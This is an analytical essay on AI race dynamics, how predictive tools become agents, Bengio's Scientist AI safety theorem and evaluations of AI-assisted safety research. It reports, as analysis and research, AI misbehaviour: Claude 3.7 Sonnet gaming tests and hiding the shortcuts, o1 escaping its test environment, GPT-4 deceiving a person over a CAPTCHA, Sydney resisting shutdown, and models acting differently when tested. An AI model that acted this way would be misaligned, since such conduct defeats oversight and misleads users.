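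Some talk of a race is prediction presented as fact. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "the Chinese won't pause". It also quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who complained that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills requiring outside audits. People also accuse companies of exaggerating the danger. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development* reports that others in the industry, and some White House officials, see Anthropic's warnings as a way to slow its rivals.

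But the race is partly real. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers and investors, and their leaders cite competition as a reason for decisions they might otherwise make differently. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is stronger against claims about what another country's government intends, because outsiders have less evidence about those intentions.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argues that a race toward a disaster that would destroy the winner too need not be a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither defected.

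An example, which is not hers, shows how the risk of disaster changes the game. Two companies each decide whether to be careful or to rush. If only one rushes, it wins. Otherwise, they are equally likely to win. Each company values its own success at 1, its rival's at 0.5 and a disaster at 0. Each company that rushes has a fixed probability of causing a disaster, while careful companies never cause one. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, only the winner could cause a disaster. The table shows a company's expected payoff.

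| Risk from each company that rushes | Both careful | It rushes, rival is careful | It is careful, rival rushes | Both rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 40% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

If the risk is 10%, a company does better by rushing whatever its rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 30%, a company should do whatever its rival does, and two companies that trust each other can both be careful. At 40%, a company should be careful even if its rival rushes. Grace is therefore right that the danger can remove the dilemma, but only if the companies believe the risk is that high. Companies that think the risk is small still face one, even if they are wrong.

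Karnofsky argued in 2011 that an owner well ahead of everyone else could leave self-improvement alone. This agrees with the rule that the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e. In practice, the lead has to be longer than the time the precautions take, and the leader has to know how long its lead is. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the US lead over China is nowhere near that long. He concludes that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

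### What an agreement would have to change

The terms an agreement needs depend on which row of the table applies. At a 30% risk, a company should be careful if it thinks there is at least a 26% chance that its rival will be careful too. At a 26% risk, it needs to be about 80% sure. In these cases, inspections can work just by assuring each side that the other is being careful. At a 10% risk, that assurance isn't enough, because a company gains 0.15 by rushing against a careful rival. If inspectors would catch half of all violations, the penalty would have to be more than 0.30, or 30% of the value of winning.

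Anthropic says a credible pause would require several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, each with a way to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic considers this harder than nuclear arms control, because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and the chips have many other uses.

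Restricting some models can shift work to others. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra models to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the share of processors given to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59.2%, but other models received 17.2% more, which made up for about 85% of the drop. By these figures, the total fell by only about 2%. An agreement that covered only the most advanced models could have the same effect, so inspectors would have to track processors as well as models.

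Competition law is another obstacle, since rivals who agree to hold back their products may be breaking it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wants a US antitrust waiver so that companies can coordinate. A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) calls on the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement that third parties can verify, alongside action by governments. Legislation would avoid the antitrust problem and bind companies that refused to sign, but only in countries that passed it.

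Amodei has proposed a rule that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate today's systems from the most dangerous ones. Six waits of 14 days would then total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because older models could keep working on research during each wait.

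Inspectors could check compliance with a waiting period from a company's records of which models its researchers used. They would have more trouble checking whether people still made the important decisions, because someone can approve an experiment without reading it. A ban on using agents for research would also be hard to check, because the same model can be an adviser or an agent depending on the code around it. Inspectors would have to examine that code inside the company and make sure that nobody changed it after they left.

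## How easily does a non-agentic system become an agent?

The code that turns an adviser into an agent can be very short, and programmers have been putting language models in loops for years. A non-agentic system might also become an agent without anyone setting out to build one. It could recommend the change as part of a plan that people then follow, or its training could give it goals. The evidence for these two routes is less direct.

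### A loop around a predictor

Bengio and colleagues describe a loop that would turn even their own Scientist AI into an agent. Software repeatedly queries the predictor about what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, and adds the result to the next query. The loop supplies the goal, the actions and the memory, so the predictor does not have to change. Tallinn's "master program" of 2011 was an early version of this loop.

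Suppose a predictor has learned from records of researchers trying to fix unstable training runs. In 10% of the records the researcher checked the data for faults, which worked 90% of the time. In the other 90% the researcher lowered the learning rate, which worked 10% of the time. The loop asks what the researcher did in a record that ended in success. By Bayes' rule,

P(action | success) = P(success | action) × P(action) / P(success)

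so the answer depends on how well an action works and also on how common it was beforehand. Out of 100 records, 10 researchers checked the data and 9 of them succeeded, while 90 lowered the learning rate and 9 of them succeeded. The predictor therefore gives each action a probability of 50%.

Asking the predictor the same question again gives the same 50% probability of checking the data. To raise that probability, someone has to run the loop, keep the attempts that succeeded and retrain the predictor on them. Suppose that in 50 of 100 new attempts the system checks the data, and 45 of these succeed. In the other 50 it lowers the learning rate, and 5 succeed. Checking the data accounts for 45 of the 50 successes, so the retrained predictor gives it a probability of 90%.

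| | Checks the data | Lowers the learning rate | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 10% | 90% | 18% |
| After one conditioning | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After two | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| After three | 99% | 1% | 89% |

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, prove that repeating this step leads to an optimal policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions that performs at least as well as any other rule. The proof covers tasks of fixed length with a finite number of situations and actions, and it requires the original predictor to give every action a probability above zero. It does not establish how many repetitions are needed.

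A loop can also avoid the retraining by using the system to estimate the probability of success after each possible action, then taking the action with the highest probability. In the example, it would check the data immediately. This is Karnofsky's pseudocode with the `report` line replaced by a command to act.

### Why a good predictor can be a poor agent

Both kinds of loop can go wrong even if the predictor is perfect. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a stock trader who always profits because of private information. A predictor trained only on the trades learns that every trade leads to a profit. A loop that uses this predictor to trade buys and sells at random, while the predictor still assigns each trade a high chance of success. A predictor trained on research papers might have a similar problem, because researchers choose experiments partly for reasons they never write down.

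The other failure occurs because the predictor predicts later moves as if an average player will make them. In a card game that Douglas and colleagues describe, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. If the predictor was trained on games by players who choose at random, two-thirds of the winners in its training data started with a heart. When asked for a winning player's first move, it therefore usually picks a heart, even though a player who keeps choosing diamonds is certain to win.

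Retraining on the system's own attempts reduces both problems. Douglas and colleagues trained a small model on every possible game of tic-tac-toe and had it play first against random opponents, scoring a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. It averaged 0.57 when it simply predicted moves, 0.71 when they asked for a winner's moves, and 0.83 after two rounds of retraining on its own games.

Before retraining, the system's tendency to choose common actions can make it safer. *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* (a corrigible system does not resist correction or shutdown) describes a video game in which a supervisor has a 1% chance of pressing a button that ends the game with a score of zero. A program that maximizes its score would disconnect the button immediately. A predictor would rarely do so if the players it learned from rarely did. Suppose 1% of those players disconnected the button,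 and this affected their scores only by preventing the shutdown. Conditioning the predictor once on a high score would raise its chance of disconnecting the button from 1% to only 1.01%, and it would take about 457 rounds of conditioning to reach 50%.

A commenter on the post pointed out that this protection is much weaker if the user asks for something extraordinary. If a record-breaking score is a thousand times as likely with the button disconnected, conditioning on that score once raises the share of cases with the button disconnected from 1% to 91%. Someone who asks for an AI more capable than any that exists is also asking for an outcome outside the records. If unusual and risky actions make that outcome much more likely, the predictor will favor them.

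### A planner that recommends its own release

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* describes a different route. Suppose the owner of a tool AI asks it for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they control, which include the AI itself. If the AI is very capable, it could use the other resources better than its owner can, so for almost any goal the best plan is to turn it into an agent with that goal. This plan looks better as the AI becomes more capable.

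"Want" is a figure of speech here, since the tool only has to rank plans by their results. The recommendation might also be indirect, such as a plan to copy the software into an agent, or to consult the AI so often that people end up doing whatever it advises. Armstrong adds that a tool might conceal this part of its plan, depending on how people had programmed its preferences. Concealment is a further assumption, because a system that ranks plans honestly would show the recommendation to its owner, who could reject it.

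The argument holds only if the possible answers include plans for using the AI, the planner can estimate what it would achieve as an agent, and the score doesn't count the risks heavily enough to rule out using it as one. It doesn't apply to narrow questions, because their possible answers don't include plans for using the AI.

| Question | Possible answers | Does the argument apply? |
|---|---|---|
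| What is the quickest route to Tunbridge Wells? | Routes | No |
| Which of these eight training recipes will score highest? | Eight recipes | No |
| What update rule would improve on Muon? | Formulas | No, if the system can return only a formula |
| How should we use 1,000 processors for three months to find a better optimizer? | Research plans | Yes |
| How can our company build the most capable AI? | Almost anything | Yes |

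The example of the route to Tunbridge Wells comes from the discussion under Armstrong's post. A commenter argued that a tool told to do something finite and stop would not create an agent, because an agent would not stop. The reply was that the tool could stop after suggesting a plan, and that plan could still be to turn the tool into an agent. Both points are right, but they apply to different requests. An instruction to stop limits what the tool does, but limiting what it recommends requires a restriction on its answers.

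Much of AI design can be posed as narrow questions. Li and colleagues built a loop that accepts only optimizers written in a restricted language, so its language models cannot propose a different arrangement. But someone still has to decide which questions to ask, which is the work an owner would most like to hand over.

For broad questions, a tool's recommendation to use an agent might be sensible. Zimmer and colleagues gave an agent an open question about Muon and had useful results within a day or so, and a human consultant might have advised the same approach. People can also decide to use an agent without an AI suggesting it. Another commenter asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more agentic when each small step seems like a good idea at the time. Such gradual changes seem a more likely problem than a tool that schemes for its release.

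Even so, Bengio and colleagues warn that if their own system is asked for plans of action, choosing the plans most likely to succeed may resemble reward maximization, with the same dangerous intermediate goals.

What current models recommend is only indirect evidence about Armstrong's claim. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for five ranked suggestions on what to study, which career to pursue, what to invest in and what business to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, and its average position in those lists was 1.23. These suggestions could be good advice, but changing only a job's title to an AI-related one also raised the models' salary estimates by about 10%, whereas the real AI jobs paid only 2.7% more than the jobs they were matched with. A model that overrates AI in this way might advise a research manager to automate too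 much. It would not need to model itself as an agent to do so, and recommending AI as a career is very different from recommending its own autonomy.

### Goals that come from training

Developers can also give a model goals unintentionally when they train it on feedback, because training strengthens whatever behavior earns the reward. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the general problem, or by changing the tests. Some users found that it put these shortcuts in other files, where they were harder to notice. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues from such cases that wanting docile tools is not enough to get them, and that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave more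 like agents.

The cheating is good evidence that a model can learn to pursue a passing result in ways that neither its developers nor its users want. It is weaker evidence that the model has a lasting goal it would pursue across tasks, because the shortcuts served only the task at hand.

Imitation is another source of goals. People write with a purpose, so a model that predicts their text has to predict purposeful behavior. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, tried to persuade some users not to shut it down. Commenters on *AGI isn't just a technology* disagreed about how much agency such models have. One thought they had surprisingly little for their intelligence. Another replied that they have a great deal, because they learned from text written by agents and produce plans even when nobody asks for them.

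These views are easier to reconcile if the goals belong to the character the model is imitating. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* argues that a predictor can write a schemer's words without having the schemer's goals. Training scores each prediction for accuracy, so a model that distorted one prediction to influence later events would usually score worse. The essay also argues that a predictor is unlikely to develop an internal optimizer with its own goals, because training would penalize its distorted predictions before the optimizer became capable enough to hide them, but it presents this as a question for experiments. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a training method for Scientist AI that is meant to prevent such goals.

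It may not matter to someone affected by the system's actions whether the goal belongs to the model or the character. An *FAQ* on "goal agnosticism", the idea of building on models without goals, acknowledges that an agent assembled from such a model will almost certainly have goals. The distinction matters more to the developer, because it is easier to stop running a character than to remove a goal from the model's weights.

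### Predictions that make themselves true

An accurate predictor can influence the world without having any goal. Suppose a company asks it which of two training recipes, A or B, will be the company's standard next year. Engineers spend their time improving whichever recipe the forecast favors, and that recipe becomes the standard 90% of the time. A forecast of 90% for either recipe would therefore be accurate if the company heard it. Bengio and colleagues point out that a purely predictive AI is effectively free to choose between such forecasts, since both would be accurate.

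The problem gets worse if developers retrain the system on how its forecasts turned out. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), where lower is better. In the example, either self-fulfilling forecast has an expected score of 0.09, while a forecast of 50% that left the engineers evenly divided would score 0.25. Retraining would therefore favor forecasts that make the company easier to predict, even though nobody asked for that. A model that learns only from existing records is not rewarded for this, because its predictions can't change what people have already written.

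A forecast can cause the outcome it predicts, as when a rumor that a bank will fail causes a run on it. But the idea that a predictor would use this effect to pursue a goal is still a conjecture.

### From text prediction to agents, 2020 to 2026

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained only to predict text. Gwern had worried that a tool might contain planning processes with dangerous aims. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* quotes him as saying that this seemed mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate agents. In 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained on human feedback as well as on text prediction.

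Users then added the loops. GPT-4 came out on March 14, 2023, and the public code repository for Auto-GPT dates from March 16. Douglas and colleagues cite Auto-GPT as an early attempt to make an agent from a language model. It had the model break a goal into steps, carried out those steps and gave the model the results. In a test for OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the model got a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) by claiming to have a vision impairment. But these agents were not very capable. JP Addison commented on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2023 that evaluators had to "coax and prod" GPT-4 into showing even rudimentary agency.

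Developers then used reinforcement learning to train models on problems that take many steps. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 broke out of its test environment during one evaluation to fix a broken test. In January 2025, Altman predicted that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. In July, according to *If Anyone Builds It*, two OpenAI researchers boasted of using their latest agent to train a better version of itself. RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026) reports that by the end of the year, updates to Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code let it complete complex tasks much more reliably and with far less human supervision.

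This history fits the theory of Douglas and colleagues quite well. Running GPT-4 in a loop produced a clumsy agent within days, but reliable agents took more than two years longer. During that time, developers used reinforcement learning to train models on the results of the models' own actions. The models also improved in other ways, so reinforcement learning does not explain all of the gain in reliability.

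How easily a system becomes an agent depends on how its developers trained it. A plain predictor needs a loop and probably a lot of further training to do long projects well. The leading models of 2026 have already had that training, so a user with access to one through a programming interface needs to add only the loop. A company that removes such a model's tools can restore them in minutes. To make the change harder to reverse, the company would also have to leave out the training, and so give up some of the model's ability.

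### How the old forecasts look now

Karnofsky doubted his forecast long before chatbots appeared, both for the technical reasons he gave in 2016 and because he had misread the silence of AI researchers. Karnofsky (2016) explains in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had assumed experts had good reasons not to worry about advanced AI, and that the difference between tools and agents was probably one of them. Then Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject wide attention. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, the longer document that his post summarizes, Karnofsky recounts that he saw no AI researchers answer the book with his argument, so he concluded that the argument was less likely to be important.

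In 2023, Addison wrote on the EA Forum that he thought both sides of the tool AI debate had been fairly wrong. AI systems were more general than supporters of tool AI had expected, but also "extremely non-agentic", which surprised him because he had thought such general ability would require agency. He still expected agents to come later.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that AI was clearly heading toward agents and that avoiding them would take coordination. He said that, unless there was a coordinated slowdown, he would count himself very wrong if the most advanced systems five years later were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions without people or to keep learning while in use. Agents already take long series of actions unaided, with more than a year of the five left, so he has avoided that outcome. It is less clear whether they learn while in use,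 since many keep notes but do not update their weights.

The institute's side also made mistakes. Its researchers had illustrated the danger with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. A program that maximizes the probability of a full cauldron might do the same. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* observed that ChatGPT, unlike the broom, usually understood what people meant and did not take requests to extremes. That was a fair criticism of the story as a prediction about language models, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hidden shortcuts suggest that a model can understand a request and still not do what the user wants.

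Some people think the distinction between tools and agents was a mistake from the start. RobertM, another commenter on the EA Forum, argued that a system able to make better plans than people is dangerous whether or not it can carry them out, because people will use the plans or connect the system to the world themselves. Users did connect GPT-4 to the world almost immediately, as this argument predicts. It is harder to judge how dangerous a system is if it can only make plans. People can refuse to carry out a plan, but that helps only if they can recognize what is wrong with it.

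## Could a non-agentic system help design AI that is both more capable and safe?

A non-agentic adviser on AI design would be most useful if people could trust its warnings as well as its plans. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio intends Scientist AI to be such a system. In 2025, he and his colleagues described three main uses for it: helping human scientists, checking the actions that AI agents propose, and helping researchers build even smarter AI more safely. They consider the last of these "particularly dangerous to attempt" with agents.

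### A world model and an inference machine

The 2025 design combines a world model, which proposes theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system considers several theories instead of settling on one. Suppose a training run keeps failing, and the world model proposes two explanations, faulty data and a learning rate that is too high. If the evidence favors neither, the system gives each a 50% probability.

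Bengio and colleagues argue that such probabilities are enough to design experiments without an agent trained by reward. In the example, suppose that lowering the learning rate fixes the run 90% of the time if the learning rate is at fault, and 10% of the time if the data is. Either result moves one explanation from 50% to 90%, which removes 0.53 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. Training a larger network, which would fail 80% of the time whichever explanation is true, removes none. Ordinary code can calculate this reduction for every candidate experiment and run the one with the largest.

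This loop is fixed, but it is more flexible than the search that found the Lion optimizer, because the world model can add a third explanation if the results fit neither of the first two. The number measures only how informative an experiment would be, so people would still have to account for the experiment's cost and danger.

Bengio and colleagues also claim that more computing power would make the system safer and more accurate. Its training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data. More computing power brings the system closer to that solution but can't make up for missing data.

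In July 2026, Bengio and 15 co-authors published a mathematical version of the proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Several of the co-authors are at LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop this kind of AI. The paper focuses on the component that gives the probabilities, called the Predictor.

### Recording who said what

Language models learn from text in which facts, mistakes, jokes and lies all look alike. Under the 2026 design, software would label the text before training. It would record direct measurements, outputs of computations and proved statements as facts, and nearly everything else as something a particular source said at a particular time. For example, it is true that the Flat Earth Society's website claims the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, even though the claim is false.

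Training makes the Predictor assess whether each claim in its data is true, as part of explaining why someone made the claim. This trains the Predictor to assess truth even on subjects where the data contains no direct measurements.

An example from AI design shows the difference this could make. Suppose 10% of newly proposed optimizers really are better than the standard one. Papers report an improvement for 90% of these, but also for 50% of the rest, because of lucky runs and weak comparisons. A model that imitates papers would report an improvement 54% of the time. A system that treats the paper as evidence would instead calculate

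P(better | a paper says so) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 17%

If an independent test comes out positive for 90% of the better optimizers and 5% of the others, a positive result would then raise the probability to 78%. A researcher choosing an optimizer needs these figures rather than the 54%.

*Safety from Honesty* lists what the relabeling software has to achieve but does not provide a finished method. It also assumes that the Predictor will learn the intended meaning of factual statements. It argues that a distorted meaning would fit the data badly, because a single fact has to account for many paraphrases, translations and measurements. The paper treats this as an assumption to test, for instance by checking whether the Predictor gives the same probability when someone rewords a question.

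### Training that ignores consequences

Retraining a predictor based on how its forecasts turned out can favor self-fulfilling forecasts. *Safety from Honesty* rules this out by requiring "consequence-invariant" training. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and its developers may not reward or select any version of it based on what happens after people use its answers. Even choosing between two saved versions by comparing their later forecasts with events would break this rule. Developers may, however, add those events to the data for a future training run as ordinary evidence.

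The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. When two self-fulfilling forecasts would both be accurate, as with the company choosing between two training recipes, the 2026 design uses a written rule outside the Predictor to choose between them, which people can read and audit. One such rule is to prefer the forecast with the lower risk of harm.

Bengio and colleagues had suggested another solution, which is to have the system predict what would happen if it did not exist or had no effect on the world. This removes any incentive for the system to steer events, but the forecast would then describe a world in which the company had never asked for it.

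### A guardrail that withholds answers

Before releasing an answer, ordinary code queries the Predictor for the probability of a harm the designers have chosen, such as the system escaping human oversight, both if people receive the answer and if they do not. The code converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if the log-odds are higher with the answer than without it by at least a set threshold.

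Suppose the threshold is an increase of 0.1 in log-odds and the risk without an answer is 1%. The guardrail would withhold an answer that raised the risk to 1.2%, an increase of 0.18, but release one that raised it to 1.05%, an increase of 0.05. However, 100 answers of the second kind could add 5 in total, which would raise the risk from 1% to about 60%. *Safety from Honesty* acknowledges that harmless-looking answers could add up in this way, and suggests giving the system a limited risk budget to spread across its answers.

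Any such limit is difficult to apply to AI design, because someone could get a complete design for a dangerous system by asking for its optimizer, architecture and data separately. The guardrail can take earlier questions into account if the surrounding code supplies them, but it would miss questions that several people asked through separate accounts.

### What the safety theorem proves

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so a Predictor that underestimated harm in the right places could get dangerous answers past it. The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces such a Predictor. It counts a Predictor as dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, it would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than an agreed total, compared with never answering. The theorem then states that

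P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

To find R, the designers would group possible Predictors by how far their answers are from the correct probabilities. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can raise that share within a group. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the chance that the trained Predictor is dangerous is at most one in a million. If C is a billion instead, the limit is 100% and the theorem provides no protection.

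Given its assumptions, the proof takes only a few lines, so the case for safety depends on whether R and C are small.

*Safety from Honesty* argues that R is small because serious harm would take many wrong judgments that fit together. In its example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 healthy users, or 10,000 in all, to cause them severe harm. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper offers this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence.

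But one fault could cause all 10,000 errors. If one Predictor in a million misunderstood "harm" in a way that hid every warning sign, R would be at least one in a million, however many judgments the harm required. The paper acknowledges this kind of problem, saying that dangerous Predictors could stop being rare if the relevant errors lie in directions where a network can vary widely with little effect on its training score.

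The paper argues that C is small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing toward harmful outcomes. A network might still develop an internal planner with its own goals. The paper argues that such a planner would have to either distort many safety-related predictions, which training penalizes, or reveal itself in the explanations the system gives for its answers. It acknowledges that beliefs a network cannot put into words might never appear in those explanations.

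Nobody can calculate R or C directly. As a partial test, the paper proposes searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar training scores. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only the danger that the Predictor itself is misaligned. *Safety from Honesty* excludes misuse, so the theorem offers no protection from an owner who asks for a powerful AI design and switches off the guardrail. The paper also excludes honest errors caused by too little data or computing, agents built around the Predictor, groups of interacting Predictors, and deliberate attacks through questions or data. The theorem also assumes that the guarded system would be safe if the Predictor's probabilities were exactly right for its data.

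Honest error may be the most important exclusion for AI design, because no dataset contains records of an AI more capable than those that already exist. Suppose the Predictor's honest estimate is a 5% chance that a proposed successor would escape human control. A strict guardrail would block that design, and probably most other ambitious ones, since uncertainty about an unfamiliar design raises the estimated risk. A looser guardrail would allow some designs with dangers that can't be detected from the data. An honest Predictor's output would at least show people how uncertain the estimate was, which advice from a system trained to please them might not.

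The guarantee doesn't automatically extend to a successor either. If people use the Predictor's advice to train an agent by reward, the theorem doesn't apply to that agent. The successor would have to be another Scientist AI, trained under the same rules, for the guarantee to carry over. This would fit Karnofsky's idea of a tool that produces a better tool for a set number of rounds. Each round would need its own evidence that R and C were small, because a larger network can fail in more ways.

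### Could Scientist AI compete?

*Safety from Honesty* argues that people or audited code can do all the acting for a non-agentic AI. This answers the objection that a competitive system has to run experiments, gather information, use tools and adapt, which seems to require an agent. The code can search databases and run simulations, then give the results to the Predictor as evidence. If a trained component chooses which tool to use, its training should reward more accurate predictions rather than effects on the world. The paper also argues, but does not test, that a Predictor could in principle match a language model trained with the same data and computing power, because relabeling removes no information from the data.

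The reply convincingly rebuts the claim that such a system could not do research at all, since AlphaEvolve and other fixed loops have already improved AI systems. It is less convincing on cost and speed. Developers made agents reliable largely by training them on the results of their own actions, but according to the paper, training the Predictor this way would reintroduce the pressure toward hidden goals that it is meant to avoid. Developers would also have to pay for a full training run, because the Predictor can't start from an existing language model, which would have learned from unlabeled text.

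The safety argument is also in tension with the reply about competition. The theorem covers a Predictor that only answers questions, but rivals may outperform such a system. If code around the Predictor pursues a goal over many steps, the whole system is an agent, which may compete better but falls outside the theorem. Its goals would at least be in code that people can read, rather than hidden in billions of weights. This would make the system easier to inspect, but it helps only if the weights contain no goals of their own, which the theorem's assumptions are meant to ensure.

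As of July 2026, LawZero's published case consisted of requirements, arguments and proofs rather than results from a working Scientist AI. As a cheaper first experiment, *Safety from Honesty* suggests training an existing language model further with the new objective and relabeled data, then testing whether it reasons more accurately and behaves more safely. This would not meet the theorem's conditions, but it could show whether the approach has practical benefits before anyone builds the full version.

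### Safety failures with a score

Someone has to judge whether a proposed successor would be safe, whatever kind of system proposes it. That judgment is easiest for failures that researchers can already measure, such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training).

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work on ten well-characterized alignment failures in small models. For each failure, the agents proposed training methods and data to improve the model's scores on several safety benchmarks without much loss of general ability. The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times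 as large.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same benchmarks. The agents' best methods outperformed the researchers', and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. But the researchers had to submit their methods without testing them, so the comparison was partly between untested ideas and the best results of a search. The result is strong evidence that agents can do this work cheaply, but weaker evidence that they have better ideas.

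Safety research problems are easy to delegate to AI agents when the results can be scored. The agents can try many methods and keep what works, and people can check the result with a separate test without having to trust the agents. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a LessWrong post, calls such problems "number-go-up tasks" and recommends giving them to AI, even untrusted AI. A fixed loop could in principle do much of the same work, so agents' results on these problems don't show that safety research needs an agent.

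As frmsaul points out, people still have to decide which numbers are worth improving, and some questions are hard to turn into a number. One such question is whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, which the designer of a successor needs to know. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues' test on larger models is a start, but a leading model may be hundreds of times as large as a small one and have abilities the small one lacks.

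The scores can also become less reliable as models get smarter. *Safety from Honesty* cites research in which models detected that they were being tested and changed their behavior. A method that teaches a model to behave well only when it recognizes a test would score as highly as one that makes it behave well everywhere.

### Judging research that has no score

When there is no score, someone has to judge a proposal by reading it. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how well AI models do this for AI safety research. They built their test as follows:

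1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals in answer to questions, many of them based on 93 human proposals from an Anthropic research program.
2. Four experienced safety researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept the judgments in which a researcher was strongly confident and the two proposals differed by at least two points.

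This left 92 pairs of proposals. A model had to say which proposal in each pair the researchers preferred.

The human judgments needed filtering because experts often disagree. Before the discussions, researchers agreed an estimated 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion and strong confidence raised this to 68%, and the two-point gap raised it to 77%. A stricter estimate, which used only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, was 83%, but it covered only 50 of the 92 pairs.

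Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so even this score is weak evidence of any skill. Someone guessing at random would do as well about 4% of the time. If 15 models all guessed at random, there would be about a 44% chance that at least one reached 60%.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although Baig and colleagues note that both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. A model can evidently be good at carrying out tasks without agreeing with experts about which research is worth doing.

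Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it got only about 4 of the remaining 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. Choosing between two designs for a successor would require this kind of comparison, but 18 pairs are too few for a firm conclusion.

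The test may also underestimate both the researchers and the model, since more time might improve the human labels and the model's answers. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and said that Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. Agreement with experts is also only a proxy for being right, because nobody carried out the 92 pairs of projects to see which ones succeeded.

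*IdeaTaste* (2026) gets closer to real outcomes, although it covers research in general rather than safety. It gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same four fields published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. When experts rated the work without knowing which proposals came from AI, the AI proposals fell furthest behind the human papers on expected success. The AI ideas that no human paper shared did worst, so they were probably weak rather than good ideas that people had missed.

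A model can also fail as a judge by approving almost everything. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can spot unsound machine-learning proposals. Llama 3.3, an older open model, accepted every proposal that experts considered sound but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. When prompted to be harsher, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but accepted only 74.4% of the sound ones.

| Llama 3.3's instructions | Chance that a proposal is sound before the review | After the model approves it |
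|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 51% |
| Harsher | 50% | 63% |

If half of all proposals are sound, as assumed in the table, approval under the standard instructions is almost no evidence that a proposal is sound. Stronger models may well do better, but anyone who relies on an AI reviewer needs to know how often it approves flawed proposals and how often it rejects sound ones.

### Errors that nobody notices

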